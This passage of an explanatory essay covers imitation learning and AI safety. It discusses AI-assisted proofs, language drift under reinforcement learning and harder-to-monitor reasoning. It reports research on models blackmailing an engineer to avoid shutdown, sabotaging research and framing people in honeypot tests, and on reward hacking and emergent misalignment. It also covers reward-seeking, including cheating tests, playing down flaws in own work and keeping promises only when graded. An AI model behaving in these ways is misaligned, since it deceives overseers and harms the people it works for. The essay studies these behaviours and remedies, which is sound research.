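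Six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026).

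*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Only a few years earlier, people mocked the leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers reliably. According to Leech and colleagues, counterexamples, which need less insight than a general proof, make up only 21 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results.

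Neither company has published a full account of how it trained its system, which limits what we can conclude about imitation from the results. OpenAI describes its system only as an unreleased internal model. Earlier reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were trained with next-token prediction and then reinforcement learning, and the newer ones very likely were too. Mathematics suits this combination because a program can check a formal proof and supply a reliable reward. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. The results are therefore strong evidence that a system which starts from imitation can innovate, but they don't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

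People also contributed directly to one of them, the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proofs still draw on what mathematicians have written. Roman Sauer, who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had several times solved problems by replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Reusing a trick in this way resembles, on a vastly larger scale, the skill generalisation that Abreu and colleagues found so difficult for a small model in 2025. It also resembles mathematicians'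 own habit, as Sauer describes it, of applying a few favourite tricks again and again. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects mathematicians to find more uses for these ideas once they understand them.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) questions whether counting theorems is the right test, arguing that the product of mathematical work is human understanding and that theorems and proofs are by-products. By that standard, a 17-million-line proof with no ordinary paper to explain it would be unfinished. This is a reasonable objection to treating mathematics as a list of solved problems, but the solutions are still new.

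### How much imitation is left?

If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps a model's language close to the human text it first learned from. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) calls the resulting gap *language drift* and defines it as the expected KL divergence between the model's language and human language, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

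Current models show signs of such drift. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, programming sessions and essays from nine leading or nearly leading models and five smaller ones. They counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include long stacks of nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator", and inanimate subjects paired with verbs that normally need a living one, as when a pattern "bites". All nine stronger models used these odd subjects and rare word combinations more often than people did in comparable writing. Most also used more stacked nouns and placed related words further apart.

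The human writing was only roughly comparable, since film subtitles stood in for ordinary chat. So Clark and colleagues also had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording. Many of the difficult features became less common, which suggests that the models had used them when simpler wording was available. But translation also tends to flatten human style, so this comparison is not conclusive on its own.

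The Olmo models provide a better clue to the cause because their developers released versions from several stages of training. The departures were small or absent after pretraining alone, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and as large as those of the leading models in the version trained to reason. This pattern fits the idea that pretraining produces a fairly close imitation of human language and later training moves the model away from it.

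In a second experiment, the researchers produced a small drift of this kind themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Any correct sentence earned a reward, but longer ones earned less. People include or drop the optional "that" in a sentence such as "I know that she left", depending on the context. The model learned to drop it more than 98 per cent of the time, and also dropped it from phrases not used in this training. Its preference for the shorter form spread to only one of four unrelated constructions.

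The strength of the effect depended on a penalty that many developers use in reinforcement learning to discourage a model from moving away from the probabilities it had before. With this penalty, the model still shifted towards shorter forms, but more gradually. Developers can adjust the penalty to control how closely the model keeps to what it learned by imitation.

The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar, but not that this pressure explains the style of the leading models, whose training Clark and colleagues could not observe. The drift can also go the other way, as with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was closer to easy reading than its predecessor, Opus 5, on almost every measure of difficulty.

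## What does imitation training mean for the safety of AI systems?

A machine that copies people is safer in some ways than one trained only to get results, because its training doesn't reward harmful shortcuts that people would avoid. But it also copies human faults, and it can learn how an AI system is supposed to behave from the stories people tell about AI. Developers can improve a model's conduct by training it on documents about well-behaved AI, though the effects don't always last or carry over to new situations. Reinforcement learning, which usually follows imitation, can lead a model to do what it predicts its grader will reward instead of what its users want.

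### The case for copying people

Suppose a company wants a program to raise its customer satisfaction score. A program trained by reinforcement learning on the score might learn to delete bad reviews. A program cloned from the company's staff would delete reviews only about as often as they did, since the score plays no part in its training. People also have long experience of how other people behave, so a good copy is easier for them to predict than a program that has found its own methods.

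Another safeguard is that a model that learned from human text writes out its reasoning in words people can read, so someone can check a plan before the model carries it out. This safeguard is getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

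Even a system that imitates people perfectly is only as safe as the people it imitates. A system that imitates them imperfectly may also end up in situations they never faced, where its training data doesn't show it what to do.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that deals with the second problem by handing difficult decisions back to the demonstrator. It learns while it acts, in a world that never resets, so it gets no practice runs.

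The learner considers many possible descriptions of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's choices well. For each action, it deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take it. These low estimates add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two descriptions of a driver at a fork both fit the evidence so far. In one, the driver goes left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. In the other, the split is 60–40. A learner that uses the lower figure for each direction goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks the driver with the remaining probability of 0.1. If only one description included a small chance of driving into the field, the lower figure for the field would be zero, and the learner would never choose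 to go there. As the learner sees more of the driver's decisions, the descriptions that still fit become more alike, and it asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability has an upper limit when the learner acts instead. The limit holds even though the learner starts with no information about the demonstrator. It applies to any event, so nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance.

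The example shows that the guarantee limits how far the learner's behaviour can differ from the driver's but still allows some difference. If the first description is true, the driver goes right 30 per cent of the time. The learner goes right by itself 30 per cent of the time, and the driver chooses right in another 3 per cent, for a total of 33 per cent. No action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely as it was with the driver in control, but over ten such steps that factor could reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. This compounding makes it important that requests for help quickly become rare, which Cohen and colleagues also prove.

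The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One of the learner's descriptions has to match the demonstrator exactly, which rarely happens with real networks. The demonstrator has to be available whenever the learner asks, and has to behave safely, because the guarantee limits accidents only relative to how often the demonstrator would have caused them. Comparing every possible description of a person is also far beyond any computer. Developers can use the general idea by having a software agent ask before it deletes files or spends money, but the proof doesn't apply to such an agent.

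### Who would have written this?

The first argument against imitation is that human text contains fraud, cruelty and common misconceptions, and a model that predicts this text well must be able to continue all of it. Choosing better demonstrators reduces this problem, but another arises when a user asks for something that no demonstrator has produced.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss this danger in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to use a very capable predictor safely. Suppose a user gives such a model the title of a document, "A complete and working cure for Alzheimer's disease", and asks it to continue. To predict the text, the model has to work out who would have written it. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to a human author and 0.001 to an advanced AI system, and estimates that a person would produce a working cure one time in a million and the AI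 system one time in a hundred. Bayes' rule then gives

P(AI author | working cure) = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001) = 0.91

If the model also predicts that advanced AI systems will be hostile, its best prediction may be a cure with a hidden trap. The model could write this without having hostile aims itself, just by accurately predicting what a hostile author would write.

A modest request wouldn't have this effect, because a human could easily have written the text it asks for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues more generally that asking more of a predictor means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. The risk may still be worth taking if the model assigns a fairly low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. In that case, asking it for text from a world in which things have gone well can work much better than just hoping that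 they will.

The argument applies most directly to a model with no training beyond prediction. Today's assistants have a character that their developers chose, so when someone asks for a cure, the choice of author is not entirely open. But a weaker version of the problem has appeared in those assistants. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that Claude was treating such tests as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a story behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

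### Do stories about AI change how models behave?

If models learn what to expect of an AI from human text, pessimistic writing about AI could help cause the behaviour it warns of. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Some models received extra synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, and others received extra documents about systems that behave well.

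The documents about misbehaviour noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. Those about good behaviour reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

OpenAI got much less encouraging results when it added the same documents to one of its own models in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Whether the documents described good or bad AI systems made little difference on more realistic tests of chatbots and agents.

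Both studies suggest that text about AI can change what a model does in situations like those in the text. Their results differ on whether the change lasts through the post-training that turns a predictor into an assistant. The studies used different models, added the documents at different stages and followed them with different post-training, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

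### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on insecure code can cause substantial emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of such code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none.

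Insecure code is an artificial case, since developers don't normally train assistants to sabotage their users. But something similar can happen by accident in reinforcement learning through *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that detects the test and prints the expected answer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions like these. Ordinary alignment training afterwards made the model behave safely in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

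MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained a model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character, and the emergent misalignment disappeared. Fouling on purpose late in a basketball game is an accepted tactic, so nobody concludes that a player who does it also steals. Similarly, if a model's training data treats exploiting a test as acceptable in some settings, learning to do it need not make the model more like a villain. The documents solve only part of the problem, because they don't stop the model from cheating on the test.

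How far bad behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on what it is associated with in human text. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Hubinger has suggested that the problem may become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AI systems, because human writing about such systems is considerably darker than human writing about today's chatbots.

### Teaching the reason as well as the action

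Kutasov and colleagues used the blackmail problem to compare several kinds of training. Their main tests are *honeypots*, fictional situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. The model can blackmail someone in one, sabotage research in another, and frame a person for a crime in a third. Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

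Their first remedy was plain imitation. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not choose the unethical option, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then generated better responses by adding instructions about honesty and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant was more likely to discuss why the unethical option was wrong, whereas in the first set it often just ignored that option.

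| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant behaved well in every example, so the actions in the second and third rows were the same and only the explanations differed. Examples of good behaviour without reasons don't show what the behaviour depends on, so the model has to infer it. Similarly, a recording of a driver stopping doesn't show whether the driver stopped because of the pedestrian or the brake light.

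The last row is the most surprising. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never trains on examples of an assistant resisting temptation. The model still did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 28 times as much text resembling them. The quality of the advice was crucial. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour in the honeypots rose to 19 per cent.

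Separate automated audits covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in these audits, while the model trained on advice did better on an earlier version of the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training directly on a test can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because the score improves while the underlying problem remains.

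Kutasov and colleagues then tried changing what the model had learned about AI before teaching it to act as an assistant. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories of AI systems behaving well. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, and described their thoughts. Adding these reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

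These results are more favourable to training on documents than OpenAI's were, perhaps partly because of what the documents said. Anthropic's documents described in detail one character that the model would later play, and Anthropic combined them with fine-tuning for the same purpose. However, the model did not fully adopt that character. It answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, and Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5.

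Seven months later, Lindsey, who works at the same company, was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with the theory that post-training selects a persona, which Lindsey helped to develop. If every example of good behaviour improved the whole character, its effects should spread as widely as those of the insecure code. This may be because assistants already behave well in most of their training examples, so another good answer reveals far less about the character than an unprovoked act of sabotage does. A model may also learn that good behaviour belongs to a certain kind of conversation. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted mostly of chats and had little effect on its behaviour as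 an agent.

### What reinforcement learning does to a safe imitator

Any safety gained from imitation also has to last through the training that follows. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning on balance now uses more computing power than pretraining. Pretraining Beam, a recent model, took less than four weeks on 6,144 chips, while reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500, at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

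Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their improvements would last through further training. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The three versions trained on the documents continued to improve and still behaved better than the fourth. But the reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model harmless, so it rewarded behaviour that the documents also encouraged. Tasks where cheating earns a higher score would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking there.

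Cheating of this sort is common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways current systems try to score well, including writing programs that work only on the test cases and playing down problems in their own work. A model might do this out of a narrow habit, or because it has learned to work out what its grader will reward. The second, called *reward-seeking*, is more worrying because it could affect the model's behaviour on any task. It is also hard to detect, since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

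Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

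grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that favoured its users' preference would have a negative gap. Using two copies also removes the effect of merely mentioning comprehensions, because both copies read about them.

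Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the articles set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

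The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. What the early version had read about graders had little effect on whether it kept its promise. The late version was much more likely to keep its promise if it believed that graders reward honesty. A developer who tested the late version with a grader that rewards honesty would get a good result but learn little about what the model would do when nobody was grading it.

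To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. The gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model, so the measure seems to work. The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a motive that was weak after the model learned to imitate human text. But they come from one run of an older model before any safety training, so they don't show how strongly released assistants seek reward.

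### Why reward-seeking spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits like this become more common. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent, and was tested on several models and training methods. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

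Suppose a developer divides 100,000 training attempts evenly among the types of task a model trains on, and a certain trick earns a high score in only one type. With ten types, the model makes 10,000 attempts at the one where the trick works. With 1,000 types, it makes only 100, so training strengthens the trick much less. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can raise the score in all 100,000 attempts either way. Lambert estimates that current models train in about a million environments, which leaves very little practice for tricks that work in only one.

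But varied training also favours good habits that help on every task, such as reading instructions carefully. Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training worked better when they varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed the tools. Varied training is therefore dangerous mainly when graders reward something other than what their developers want. If graders did this in only a few tasks, a model that did good work would score almost as well as one that worked out what its grader rewards.

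Imitation still affects the outcome, because it determines how often a model reasons about its grader before reinforcement learning begins. Human text contains many examples of such reasoning, such as students who revise only what the examiner is likely to ask. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, when this reasoning was rarer at the start, reward-seeking took over only if training was more varied. The boundary between reward-seeking taking over and not doing so was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the starting rate multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. In the toy model, better imitation data can therefore delay reward-seeking, but sufficiently varied training can still produce it.
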